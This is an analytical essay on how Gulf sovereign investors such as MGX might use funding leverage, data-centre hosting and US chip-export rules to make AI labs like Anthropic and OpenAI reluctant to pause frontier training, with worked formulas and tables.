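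Microsoft, Nvidia and the other companies that bought shares privately alongside the IPO may own many of the Class N shares, but that would still leave room for a state fund's older shares. Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares, lists MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and Temasek among the investors in Anthropic's private rounds, but not the share class their holdings converted into. If MGX's older shares are in Class N, its vote is much smaller than 1.4%. That would reassure people who worry about Gulf influence, but it would make almost no difference to Anthropic's decisions.

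Gilson and Milhaupt conceded the main limit of their proposal to suspend a state investor's votes, which is that a large shareholder "need not always cast a vote to sway management". Suspending Mubadala's votes at General Electric, for example, would not have affected their joint finance company. A government without a vote would still stand to lose as much from a pause, and it could still offer a lab land, electricity or a contract with its ministries. The lab's managers would also know that the fund had bought into earlier rounds and might invest in the next one, whatever class of share it held.

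## Can a state investor without votes still make it costly for a lab to pause?

Two months before Qatar's sovereign fund first invested in Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and published long extracts, and Oladimeji (2025), in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*, dates it to 20 July 2025. Amodei told staff he expected Gulf investors to gain some influence even without votes or board seats, because Anthropic would hope for more of their money later. This is refinancing leverage, the influence an investor has because the company may need its money again.

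### Amodei's argument

Amodei put the capital available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more and wrote that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it. He has long argued that a safety-minded company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry. By that reasoning, falling behind would defeat the company's purpose, which also makes it hard to justify pausing alone.

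Anthropic turned out to need Gulf money less than Amodei feared. In 2026 it raised about $175 billion from two funding rounds and its IPO, and MGX seems to have supplied only a small part of the first round. But he could not have known this in July 2025, and MGX's later contributions are still secret.

He then limited the deal to "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", with no agreement to build data centres in the Gulf. He thought authoritarian governments could use control of chips and large training sites to gain military dominance or pressure democracies. He was happy to sell Claude in the region as long as Anthropic enforced its usage policy.

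Anthropic seems to have kept its Gulf funding "purely financial". It is not on the list of companies exempted from chip licences for the UAE, and no Gulf fund is known to have a seat on its board. But the contract's terms don't show the investor's reasons for signing, and Anthropic can't ensure that the UAE's national security adviser thinks only about returns.

Amodei conceded that the "implicit promise" of investing in later rounds could give Gulf investors "some soft power" and make their requests a bit harder to resist. He also worried that the largest sums might come only with concessions. He had data centres and chips in mind, and he doesn't mention pauses in the published extracts. Still, a lab that hopes for an investor's money has the same reason to avoid a pause the investor would dislike.

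His answer was to take whatever money Anthropic could get without conditions, which he thought would still be many billions, and "hold firm if they ask". There is some reason to believe him, because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026 and suffered heavily for it, although government contracts brought in under 2% of its revenue, according to Financial Express (2026).

A lab's willingness to refuse investors "if they ask" doesn't stop them from influencing a decision to pause. A chief executive can guess that a large investor would object and drop the idea before the investor says anything. Refusing an actual demand is also harder when the lab has no other investors to turn to.

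### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics objected at once. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* called Anthropic's plan a "major reversal", since the company had refused Saudi money a year earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the plan with Amodei's earlier claim that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. The Intercept returned to the subject in 2026, after Anthropic published a paper on the need for democracies to lead in AI. Matthew Tokson, a law professor, told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi resembles China in its use of AI surveillance. He said that Anthropic's decision to accept Abu Dhabi's money suggests its anti-authoritarian arguments are more cynical than sincere. Anthropic declined to comment.

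In a reply he had prepared, Amodei wrote that it is "perfectly consistent" to want a rule forbidding everyone to do something and then to do it reluctantly if the rule fails and everyone else does it. The logic is sound. Someone who favours higher taxes has no duty to send the treasury extra money while their neighbours pay the old rate.

But the reply doesn't quite fit, because Anthropic didn't do what it had wanted to ban. The rule it had "vociferously" supported would have kept big data centres out of the Middle East. When the rule failed, rival labs seemed willing to train their largest models there, and Anthropic took Gulf investment to make up for the disadvantage. A better defence is that Amodei's principle concerned who sets the terms for AI, and an investor with 1% or 2% of the shares doesn't set them. This defence works only if the lab's need to refinance gives such an investor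 little leverage.

The reply could also excuse a lab that favours a slowdown for everyone but keeps going at full speed until a law requires one. Amodei has gone a little further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws to slow AI development, along with some voluntary steps by Anthropic. One proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model may help to build the next one. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. That is less than a quarter of the shorter period, and it gives a rough idea of how much delay the company will accept before its rivals have to do the same.

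### What a government can do that a pension fund can't

Any investor that dislikes a pause can skip the next funding round. A government can also tie its money to things that only governments control, such as permission to build on its land, electricity from its grid or a contract with its ministries. Abu Dhabi has several of these ties to OpenAI. MGX backed the company's Stargate data-centre project in January 2025, and four months later OpenAI announced plans for a data centre in Abu Dhabi, according to WIRED. There is no public evidence that either deal was a condition of the other. A Gulf government would find it harder to use chips as leverage over an American lab, because the US government controls their export.

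A government may also give up a profit to discourage a lab from pausing. Suppose a lab that has just paused offers an investor shares worth $10 billion for $9 billion. A pension fund would take the $1 billion discount, whatever it thinks of the pause. A government that values its strategic loss from each pause at more than $1 billion might refuse, hoping to prevent the next one. Its threat to withhold money is therefore more believable than the pension fund's. MGX has less freedom to turn down such a deal with Fund I, whose outside investors expect a return.

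Finally, people may assume a state fund has a policy reason for not investing. If a venture capital firm skips a funding round, other investors will probably wonder whether the price is too high, but if MGX skips one, they may wonder whether Sheikh Tahnoon has learned something or Washington has objected. MGX might only have spent its budget for the year. The lab can't tell the reason either, so it might give up a pause to satisfy a policy that doesn't exist.

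Openly pressuring a lab would be risky for the fund. Other American companies would notice that Emirati money came with conditions, and CFIUS considers informal arrangements when it decides whether a foreigner controls a company. A Gulf government that wanted to influence a lab would have good reason to avoid stating its wishes openly.

Some corporate investors also supply things a lab needs besides money. Nvidia has put about $30 billion into OpenAI and makes the chips OpenAI depends on. It would presumably sell fewer chips if labs trained less, so a lab's managers might fear Nvidia's reaction to a pause more than Abu Dhabi's.

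### How many months is an investor worth?

Leverage depends on how easily a lab can replace the money. Take an illustrative lab that spends $4 billion a month and needs to raise $60 billion, enough for 15 months. If an investor would supply a share *s* of the round, *R*, and others would replace a fraction *r* of that investor's money, then losing the investor costs the lab

$$\text{months lost}=\frac{sR\,(1-r)}{\text{monthly spending}}$$

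| Investor's share of the round | What other investors do | Money missing | Months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Replace none of it | $6 billion | 1.5 |
| 40% | Replace none of it | $24 billion | 6 |
| 40% | Replace three-quarters of it | $6 billion | 1.5 |
| 10% | Investors with another 20% leave too | $18 billion | 4.5 |

A big investor that others are eager to replace has no more leverage than a small one that nobody will replace. In the last row, a small investor's withdrawal does three times the damage that losing its money alone would do, because other investors leave too. A fund chaired by a security official could plausibly have that effect.

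A pause may also save money. If it cut the lab's spending to $3 billion a month, the $36 billion left after the 40% investor withdrew would last 12 months instead of nine. The saving would be smaller if the lab lost customers or still had to pay rent on idle chips.

The example also suggests how to estimate α, the weight the lab gives to the state's goals. Let *H* be the harm to the lab if the investor leaves, and *p* the lab's estimate of the chance that a pause would make the investor leave. The expected harm, *pH*, replaces αS in the rule, so α = *pH*/S. In the earlier example with a small strategic loss, B was 10, L was 8 and S was 5. If *H* is 10, the lab gives up the pause once *p* reaches 0.2, which makes α equal to 0.4. Because *p* is the lab's own estimate, the lab may give up the pause even if the investor would have stayed.

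### OpenAI needs money and Anthropic has it

OpenAI is close to the illustrative lab. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which cites The Information. That is about $3.75 billion a month in 2026 and $3.3 billion a month in 2027.

OpenAI's latest funding round has gone badly. In September the company was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but it has since lowered its target to up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the first instalment on 6 November. A few days later CNBC put the total at $15 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, but on 1 December the Financial Times still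 put it at about $11 billion. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of his wealthy clients wanted to invest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

MGX is expected to take part. By the Financial Times' figure, the missing $9 billion would cover 2.7 months of OpenAI's cash burn in 2027. If MGX supplied 10% of a $20 billion round, its $2 billion would cover about 18 days. So MGX probably can't threaten OpenAI's survival, but its money is hard to replace in a round that others are avoiding, and other investors might see its absence as a bad sign.

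Borrowing is a poor substitute. OpenAI has no official credit rating, which makes affordable loans hard to get, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. The $122 billion OpenAI raised in March would cover almost three years at this year's rate if investors have paid all of it, but the company doesn't publish how much cash it holds.

SoftBank has supplied about $65 billion, so it must matter far more to OpenAI than MGX does. The investors who are now balking complain about the price and the losses. They would probably object to a long pause too, since OpenAI is asking them to believe that its revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027. That pressure belongs in the commercial loss, L, and OpenAI would feel it even if no government owned any shares.

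Anthropic is in a much stronger position. It expected about $79.4 billion from its IPO, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and raised another $26 billion from technology companies in a concurrent private sale. It spent about $5 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). At that rate, the total of about $105 billion would cover roughly five years of computing.

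Demand was strong enough that Anthropic increased the number of shares on sale from 825 million to 980 million and priced them above its advertised range of $70 to $78. If MGX had stayed away, someone else would have bought its allocation. In the formula, *r* was close to 1 and MGX's leverage was close to zero.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
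| Operating loss, same quarter | About $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Latest fundraising | $11–15 billion of up to $20 billion | About $105 billion |
| Stock-market listing | Planned for the first half of 2027 | 19 November 2026 |

The OpenAI revenue figure comes from CNBC's reporting, as summarised in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

Anthropic's financial cushion is smaller than it looks. According to Financial Express, by the end of September it had committed to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure, which is 8.5 times what it raised in November. It can meet those commitments only if its revenue keeps growing fast, and it may have to raise money again if growth slows.

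### Does a stock-market listing end the leverage?

A state investor without votes has much less power to make a pause costly once the lab is publicly listed. A listed company can sell new shares to thousands of buyers at a public price, so it no longer needs any particular fund to agree to a round, and few people will know if MGX declines to buy.

A state fund without votes could still sell its shares. MGX's stake in Anthropic is worth at least $20 billion, and a rapid sale might push the price down. Anthropic would not lose cash directly, but its next share issue would raise less, and the shares it pays to staff would be worth less. The fall would also reduce the value of MGX's remaining shares. Anthropic's $26 billion private sale shows that a listed lab may still raise large sums from chosen investors, and a state fund could be one of them next time.

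The listing also puts new pressure on managers, who now see how the share price responds to every decision. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by January. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. If MGX's stake was still worth about $20 billion, it gained some $1.4 billion on paper.

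One morning's trading is weak evidence, because the delay was short and rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may have drawn some buyers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei himself wrote of "costly delays" to the company's releases. It also reports that Anthropic's value fell from $2 trillion on its first day to around $1.3 trillion, but the lower figure may leave out shares not yet issued, such as those promised to staff.

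Still, the episode suggests that cash makes a pause easier. Six weeks of computing at the third quarter's pace costs about $2.3 billion, roughly 2% of what Anthropic had just raised. On the day of the listing Amodei promised not to "bend to either business or political pressure" and said the money had strengthened the company's resolve. He had already called for a slower pace in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, before Anthropic sold its shares, which weakens the possible objection that he waited for the money before announcing a delay.

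Amodei's restraint has limits unrelated to money. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Would money promised in advance help?

Investors who commit money unconditionally before a lab decides whether to pause can't withhold it afterwards. The illustrative lab could collect its whole $60 billion at the start and pause for six months, and no investor could punish it until the next round. By then the lab might have a better model or other investors to approach. It would still hope to raise another round, though, so getting the money in advance delays investors' leverage over refinancing but doesn't remove it.

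Conditions on the investment could make a pause even more costly. If the $60 billion came in four instalments of $15 billion, with the second due when the lab released its next model, a pause would automatically delay enough money to cover nearly four months' spending. The investor wouldn't have to make threats or explain its motives, and a state fund could truthfully say it was only following the contract. A lab that wants the freedom to pause should refuse such milestones from any investor, or at least make sure the contract excuses safety delays.

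A cash reserve protects a lab more reliably than a promise does. The reserve has to cover the pause itself and the time needed to replace an investor who leaves because of the pause. For a six-month pause and a six-month search, the illustrative lab would need $48 billion. At its forecast cash burn for 2027, OpenAI would need $40 billion, twice the size of the funding round it is struggling to fill.

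## Does hosting a lab's data centres give a state more power than owning its shares?

A lab with $100 billion in cash can risk displeasing an investor, but it can't train a model without chips and electricity. OpenAI plans to get some of both in Abu Dhabi. The state that hosts a data centre can police the building and ration its power, which is far more than a 1% shareholder can do. But Gulf governments have also invested in data centres in other countries, where another government has those powers.

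### Data centres in the United States and France

MGX backs Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, alongside SoftBank and Oracle. The partners plan to spend as much as $500 billion on American sites by 2029, according to Gulf News. *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*, a Tom's Hardware article, puts the computing capacity of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at about 820 megawatts, though some of that may not be running yet.

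MGX and its partners also bought Aligned Data Centers, an American company, for about $40 billion. Varghese reports that they have completed the purchase and committed another $5 billion to expand the business. In France, MGX plans to develop up to 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity with Bpifrance, the state's investment bank, and Mistral, a French AI developer that will get priority access.

Abu Dhabi is an investor under another government's laws at all these sites, so its power over a lab there is much like a shareholder's. MGX could refuse to pay for the next building or push for a higher rent. But American courts would enforce a tenant's lease, and an American order to stop training would apply in Texas even if MGX objected.

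A data-centre owner's financial interest differs slightly from a shareholder's, because a company like Aligned can rent a paused tenant's space to another lab. For both the owner and a shareholder such as MGX, an industry-wide pause would hurt more than a pause by one lab.

The French campus could make an American pause less harmful to the UAE. If every US lab stopped training, Mistral could keep training at a site that Abu Dhabi helped to pay for, and the emirate would have a supplier outside the United States. That would only help if Mistral's models were good enough to replace the American ones.

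### Data centres in the Gulf

Stargate UAE is a planned 1 GW computing cluster, the first phase of the 5 GW project that came out of the chip agreement with Washington. It will cost $30 billion, and G42, which Sheikh Tahnoon controls, leads the project, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 is building the cluster and will run it with OpenAI and Oracle, according to Benin Web TV's *Émirats : le projet IA de 5 GW revu après les frappes iraniennes*.

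The first 200 MW was due in 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* calls it almost finished, but Gulf News still described the campus as under construction in the week of Anthropic's IPO. Sources told Reuters that the remaining 4 GW would probably be spread over several sites because of the Iran war. At full capacity, the project could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

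Saudi Arabia's plans are less advanced. The state-controlled oil company Saudi Aramco bought 49% of HUMAIN on 1 November, and the state-controlled Public Investment Fund kept 51%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. In November 2025 Elon Musk announced that xAI would develop a 500 MW data centre with HUMAIN. The first phase would be 50 MW, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* describes the deal as a framework agreement, which usually leaves the binding terms for later.

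HUMAIN has since ordered more Nvidia chips, including 50 MW worth for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That amount matches xAI's first phase, but the customer could be another company.

| Site | Who owns or runs it | Main tenant | Planned capacity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, United States | Venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX | OpenAI | Several campuses, with about 820 MW at Abilene | Partly built |
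| Aligned, United States | MGX and partners | Various | Existing sites, plus $5 billion for expansion | Purchase completed |
| Campus AI, France | MGX, Bpifrance and Mistral | Mistral has priority | Up to 3 GW | Announced |
| Stargate UAE | G42, with OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI | 1 GW | First 200 MW nearly finished |
| xAI site, Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN and xAI | xAI | 500 MW | Framework agreement from 2025 |
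| Oxagon, Saudi Arabia | DataVolt, with HUMAIN | Nebius, up to 50 MW | 360 MW in the first phase | 100 MW under construction |

The Oxagon figures come from NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026) and EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). DataVolt is a Saudi data-centre developer, and Nebius is a cloud company that rents out computing power. HUMAIN already has some working machines. Its cloud service uses Nvidia chips to serve government and business customers, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026).

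### The agreements of 2 November

The four agreements OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi on 2 November cover the use of its models and add no new data centres. ADNOC, the state oil company, will run GPT models on G42's machines in the UAE. More than 40,000 ADNOC employees already have ChatGPT, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* (2026). The emirate's government will convert regulations into a form AI can read, so that models can help officials check permit applications. So far that consists of one pilot, on food imports, according to The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*.

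Mubadala will use OpenAI's technology to analyse investments. The fourth agreement runs for five years and commits OpenAI and G42's subsidiary Inception42 to spreading AI among the country's ministries, companies and schools. The official text gives no sums for any of the four agreements, according to Infobae's *OpenAI firmó cuatro acuerdos en Abu Dabi* (2026).

OpenAI was seeking billions of dollars from Emirati state investors at the time, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI’s Altman travels to UAE to sign energy, investment deals*. This combination of fundraising and commercial agreements resembles General Electric's joint venture with Mubadala. Nobody has shown that the funding depended on these agreements, and a company that sells AI has an obvious reason to want a government and an oil company as customers.

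A delay to OpenAI's next model would not affect any of this work. The emirate would lose much more if OpenAI had to withdraw a model already in use, as Anthropic did in June.

### Who can stop a training run, and who can continue one?

A training run is a computing job that uses thousands of chips to develop one model, often for months. The lab regularly saves a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, so that it can restart after a fault. Almost anyone with access to the building can stop a run by cutting the power, but continuing one requires the latest checkpoint, the training data, the lab's software and engineers who understand them.

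| Who | Can they stop the run? | Can they keep it going? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab, as tenant | Yes, with a command | Yes, at this site or another |
| The operator | Yes, by cutting power or the network | Only with the lab's checkpoint, data and software |
| The host state | Yes, through the operator or the power grid | Only if it seizes the same things |
| The US government | Yes, by an order to the lab | Only by persuading the lab |

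Hosting a lab's data centres gives a state no direct way to prevent a pause. Abu Dhabi could stop OpenAI from training in the emirate, but it could not force OpenAI to train. It could still threaten to shut down something OpenAI wants to keep running, such as the service it sells to customers in the region.

How much that threat would hurt depends on the lab's capacity elsewhere. Suppose a lab has *D* megawatts at home and *F* abroad, uses all of it for one job, and then loses the foreign site. The job takes

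$$\frac{D+F}{D}$$

times as long. If the 820 MW at Abilene were OpenAI's only other site, losing the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would stretch a six-month job to about 7.5 months. Losing the full 1 GW would stretch it to more than 13. The real delay would be much shorter because OpenAI has other computing capacity, and labs rarely spread one training run across continents anyway. So hosting gives Abu Dhabi little power over OpenAI's training today, but it could give it more if the campus is finished and OpenAI comes to rely on it.

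Hosting also creates a risk of theft, separate from any power to stop work. Any data centre that runs a model holds a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who controls the building has a better chance of stealing them than someone attacking over the internet, and owning shares gives no such access. Encryption and strict limits on who may enter the computer halls reduce the risk. Keeping training in Texas and using Abu Dhabi only to serve customers does not remove it, because the finished model's weights are still stored in Abu Dhabi.

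### What the chip rules allow

The US government has power over a Gulf data centre even before it opens, because the best chips cannot be exported without its permission. Doubts about Saudi Arabia's access to these chips delayed the xAI deal, according to a New York Times report cited in Capital Brief's *Musk’s xAI to build 500MW data centre in Saudi data with Nvidia*.

The 35,000 chips that Washington initially approved for G42 in 2025 would use roughly 82 MW, less than half of the 200 MW planned for Stargate UAE's first phase. This estimate assumes about 2.3 kilowatts per chip, based on EnterpriseAM's report that HUMAIN's next 14 MW of Nvidia systems will contain about 6,000 chips. At that rate, filling all 200 MW would take about 86,000 chips. G42's American partners might have supplied the rest with chips they had permission to export themselves.

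A July 2026 rule let G42 and several American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without licences. Before the rule, a US government that wanted to slow AI development could have stopped approving licences for G42, and the chips would have stayed in the United States. Now the chips ship unless the government intervenes, which would mean publicly withdrawing the exemption. This holds until April 2027, G42's deadline to become a US company.

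The public knows little about the security conditions. US law generally keeps the details of export licences confidential, so outsiders can learn how many chips Washington approved but not what G42 or HUMAIN promised in return. One known promise is the UAE's agreement to cut its AI ties with China, reported by The Straits Times. The conditions that would matter for a pause are any requirements for the operator to report large training runs, check who its customers are or admit American inspectors. The companies' leases are also private, including any terms on what happens when a lab stops using the machines.

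Washington can also control the models. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic treated giving foreigners access to a model as an export. If that approach survives in court, officials could stop an American lab from sending a model to Abu Dhabi even when the chips are already there. Such a restriction would take effect at once, whereas a new chip restriction would leave the UAE with the chips it had already received.

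### If a lab pauses and the host wants the machines busy

Suppose a lab rents 200 MW in the Gulf for a hypothetical $2 billion a year and pauses training for six months. If the lease requires payment whether or not the lab uses the machines, the landlord loses nothing and the lab pays $1 billion for idle chips. If a rival then pays the lab $800 million to use them until the pause ends, the pause costs the lab only $200 million in rent, but the rival gets the use of about 86,000 chips.

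The paused lab therefore has its own financial reason to let the rival in. Refusing would cost it $800 million, which belongs in its commercial loss, L. If the rival uses the chips for training, the industry as a whole may not slow down at all. An American landlord would also want to re-let the space, and SpaceX itself rents out computing capacity, so this problem is not specific to the Gulf.

Unlike most private landlords, Abu Dhabi owns shares in several labs, so if one paused training, it could give that lab's capacity to another. xAI would be a convenient replacement for OpenAI because both are exempt from chip licences in the UAE. Abu Dhabi might also insist on keeping the site busy to avoid embarrassment, even at a lower rent. But it could do that without speeding up the race by letting ADNOC and the ministries run existing models on the spare chips. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison,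 has said that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to advanced models. If that is its main purpose, a training pause would barely affect it.

HUMAIN would find it harder to cope with a customer that stopped using its data centres. According to EnterpriseAM, HUMAIN wants to sign up customers before it builds, then use their contracts to attract lenders. An unnamed American client accounts for 50 of the 84 MW in its expanded Nvidia order. Lenders will want that client to pay whatever happens, so HUMAIN has good reason to refuse a clause letting a lab stop paying during a safety pause.

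Before signing, a lab that expects to pause could ask for the right to leave the machines idle and for a ban on the landlord renting them to another frontier lab in the meantime. A clause that took away capacity the lab had stopped using would discourage a pause, because the lab could lose its place for years after stopping for six months. If any of the Gulf contracts contain terms like these, the companies have kept them secret.

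### If Washington orders a pause and the host objects

The US government would address an order to stop training to the lab. OpenAI is an American company, so its engineers would have to stop a training run in Abu Dhabi just as they would in Texas. G42 could keep the electricity on, but it could not lawfully continue the run with OpenAI's software. If it tried, it would risk losing its supply of American chips for a half-trained model that few people outside OpenAI know how to finish.

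An order to withdraw models already in use would cause a worse dispute, because G42's "sovereign AI" customers expect their own government to make the final decision. The UAE could tell the operators to keep serving the ministries while Washington told them to stop. Oracle would have to consider its American obligations first. G42 answers to Abu Dhabi today, but if it becomes a US company, it will have much more difficulty following an Emirati order that conflicts with an American one.

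Both governments could retaliate. Abu Dhabi could delay its American investments or cut the power to the site, and Washington could stop chip deliveries or take away the UAE's export status. Washington probably has more leverage while the campus is unfinished. At 2.3 kilowatts per chip, the full allowance of 500,000 chips a year would fill about 1.2 GW, so 5 GW would take a little over four years. After that, the UAE would own enough chips to manage without new ones for some time. It could use them for Mistral's models, for models whose weights anyone can download, or for its own projects, and an order to OpenAI would not stop any of these uses.

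A host state is more useful than a shareholder to a lab that wants to defy its own government, but only if the lab is willing to break American law, and no frontier lab has suggested that it would be. Hosting is more likely to affect the earlier decision about whether to order a pause. American officials would have to consider whether chips already in the Gulf would go on training models while those in the United States stood idle, and a host government could raise this with them.

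### The dispute over large Gulf sites

Critics, including Amodei in his July 2025 memo, say Gulf data centres give authoritarian governments control of part of the AI supply chain. G42's past use of Huawei equipment and Sheikh Tahnoon's alleged links to surveillance make the concern more specific. A host that still has the chips after its American partners leave can also run whatever it likes on them.

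Defenders reply that the Gulf governments will build data centres anyway, so American companies should supply them. The UAE gave up its AI ties with China to get Nvidia's chips. American cloud companies will also use some of G42's chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, so they will have staff and customers to protect there. Washington would have much less leverage over a campus full of Chinese chips.

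The defenders' case depends on whether China could have replaced the United States. Chinese firms can build data centres. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese company Envision put up the first 120 MW of a campus in Inner Mongolia in less than a year, at what researchers estimated to be a fifth of the American cost. But Abu Dhabi already has land, money and electricity, and it lacks chips. If China's own companies want every advanced chip they can get, Beijing has few to spare for the Gulf, and Washington could have asked for more in return for American chips.

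Governments could enforce a slowdown more easily with American chips in Abu Dhabi than with Chinese chips there, but more easily still if the American chips were in Texas. Defenders of the exports usually make the first comparison and critics the second, so both can be right. The conditions on the chips matter more than the principle of exporting them. If G42 must report large training runs and admit inspectors, Washington could enforce a slowdown in Abu Dhabi nearly as well as at home. If G42 only has to keep Chinese customers out, a rival lab could train there during an American lab's pause without G42 breaking any of its promises.

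## Could state investors make a pause easier?

A state investor might mind a pause less than other shareholders. It may be able to wait longer for its money, and MGX owns stakes in the labs that would gain a pausing lab's customers. Mubadala, which co-founded MGX, also owned a chipmaker that stopped pursuing the most advanced chips in 2018. If Abu Dhabi would accept a pause in AI as readily, the strategic loss, S, may be small or negative, and a larger influence weight would do little harm.

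An investor's patience and its shares in rival labs affect its own money, which is not part of S in the rule for pausing. They matter because they make the investor less likely to withhold its next cheque if the lab pauses.

### Investors that can wait

A venture capital fund usually lasts about ten years, and its managers must sell its holdings and repay investors by the end. A government investing its savings has no such deadline. The Qatar Investment Authority, for example, invests partly for later generations.

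If a pause only delays the investor's payoff by *t* years, the fraction of the stake's value that it loses depends on the yearly return, *d*, that the investor requires:

$$\text{loss}=1-\frac{1}{(1+d)^{t}}$$

A six-month pause costs an investor that requires a 5% annual return about 2.4% of its stake's value, and one that requires 20% about 8.7%. On a $20 billion stake, those losses are roughly $480 million and $1.7 billion. A two-year pause would cost the two investors 9.3% and 30.6%.

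The formula assumes that a pause delays the payoff without shrinking it. If the lab's customers leave for good, even a patient investor loses that revenue. A government that is willing to wait for returns can still be impatient about security. An official who expects China to pull ahead within two years will still worry about a pause, even if the state's fund plans for the next thirty.

MGX also has reason to hurry because it owes Fund I's outside investors a return, and its board discussed early sales in October. A firm about to sell shares has reason to dislike anything that lowers their price, even for a few months.

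MGX's Anthropic shares are now easy to sell. Investors in the Series H round paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share in May, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). By the close of the first day's trading, less than six months later, they had gained 65%. Anthropic (2026) reported that 1.127 billion shares were sold in the IPO, including an extra allotment for the banks. MGX holds at least about 206 million shares, equal to 18% of the number sold, so the market could probably absorb a gradual sale.

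But MGX bought more Anthropic shares in the IPO, a month after the board meeting, as Fitzgerald reported. That is evidence against MGX being in a hurry to leave, though an investor hoping for a quick first-day profit would have bought too.

Other Abu Dhabi money has stayed in the industry after making gains. EnterpriseAM's *Alpha Dhabi recycles its SpaceX and Anthropic gains* (2026) reports that Alpha Dhabi committed 9.2 billion dirhams in 2022 to a fund that holds shares in SpaceX, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras. By June 2026 its stake in the fund was worth 14.3 billion dirhams. Alpha Dhabi has now agreed, subject to approvals, to put $1 billion into the same manager's next fund, using some of the cash the first one paid out.

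An investor that is patient with the AI industry may still be no help to a lab that pauses. It could, for example, sell its Anthropic shares and put the proceeds into OpenAI.

Altman has said that OpenAI delayed its IPO to deal with safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO: AI firm prices shares at $83*. The delay also means MGX must wait longer before it can easily sell its OpenAI shares. That doesn't seem to have driven MGX away, since it was in talks in October to join OpenAI's next funding round. But postponing a listing costs an investor less than stopping work on the next model.

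### Owning the rivals too

Economists call it common ownership when one investor holds shares in competing companies. When one company loses customers to another, the common owner recovers some of its loss through its shares in the other. In the earlier example, a pause at Anthropic still cost MGX $1.75 billion after its gains on the rival labs. MGX would have broken even if the rivals' shares had risen by about 17% instead of 5%.

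The result changes if the pausing lab is a small part of the portfolio. Suppose MGX held only $5 billion of that lab and $35 billion of its rivals. If the pausing lab's shares again fell 10% and the others rose 5%, MGX would lose $0.5 billion and gain $1.75 billion, so the pause would leave it $1.25 billion better off.

That explains what the investor would like, but the lab's managers decide whether to pause. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, set out the standard way to estimate how far managers take such an investor's other holdings into account. They separate an owner's financial interest, its share of the profits, from its control over decisions. Managers are assumed to care about what each owner earns from all its holdings, and to care more about owners with more control. The first lab then values a dollar of the second lab's profit at λ dollars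 of its own:

$$\lambda_{12}=\frac{\sum_i \gamma_{i1}\,\beta_{i2}}{\sum_i \gamma_{i1}\,\beta_{i1}}$$

Here β is owner *i*'s share of a lab's profits and γ is the owner's control over that lab, with 1 and 2 marking the two labs. The first lab ignores its rival's profits if λ is 0 and behaves as though the two had merged if λ is 1.

Suppose an investor holds 2% of both labs, and 98 other owners hold 1% each of the first lab and none of the second. If control is proportional to shares, then

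$$\lambda_{12}=\frac{0.02\times0.02}{0.02\times0.02+98\times0.01\times0.01}=\frac{0.0004}{0.0102}\approx0.04$$

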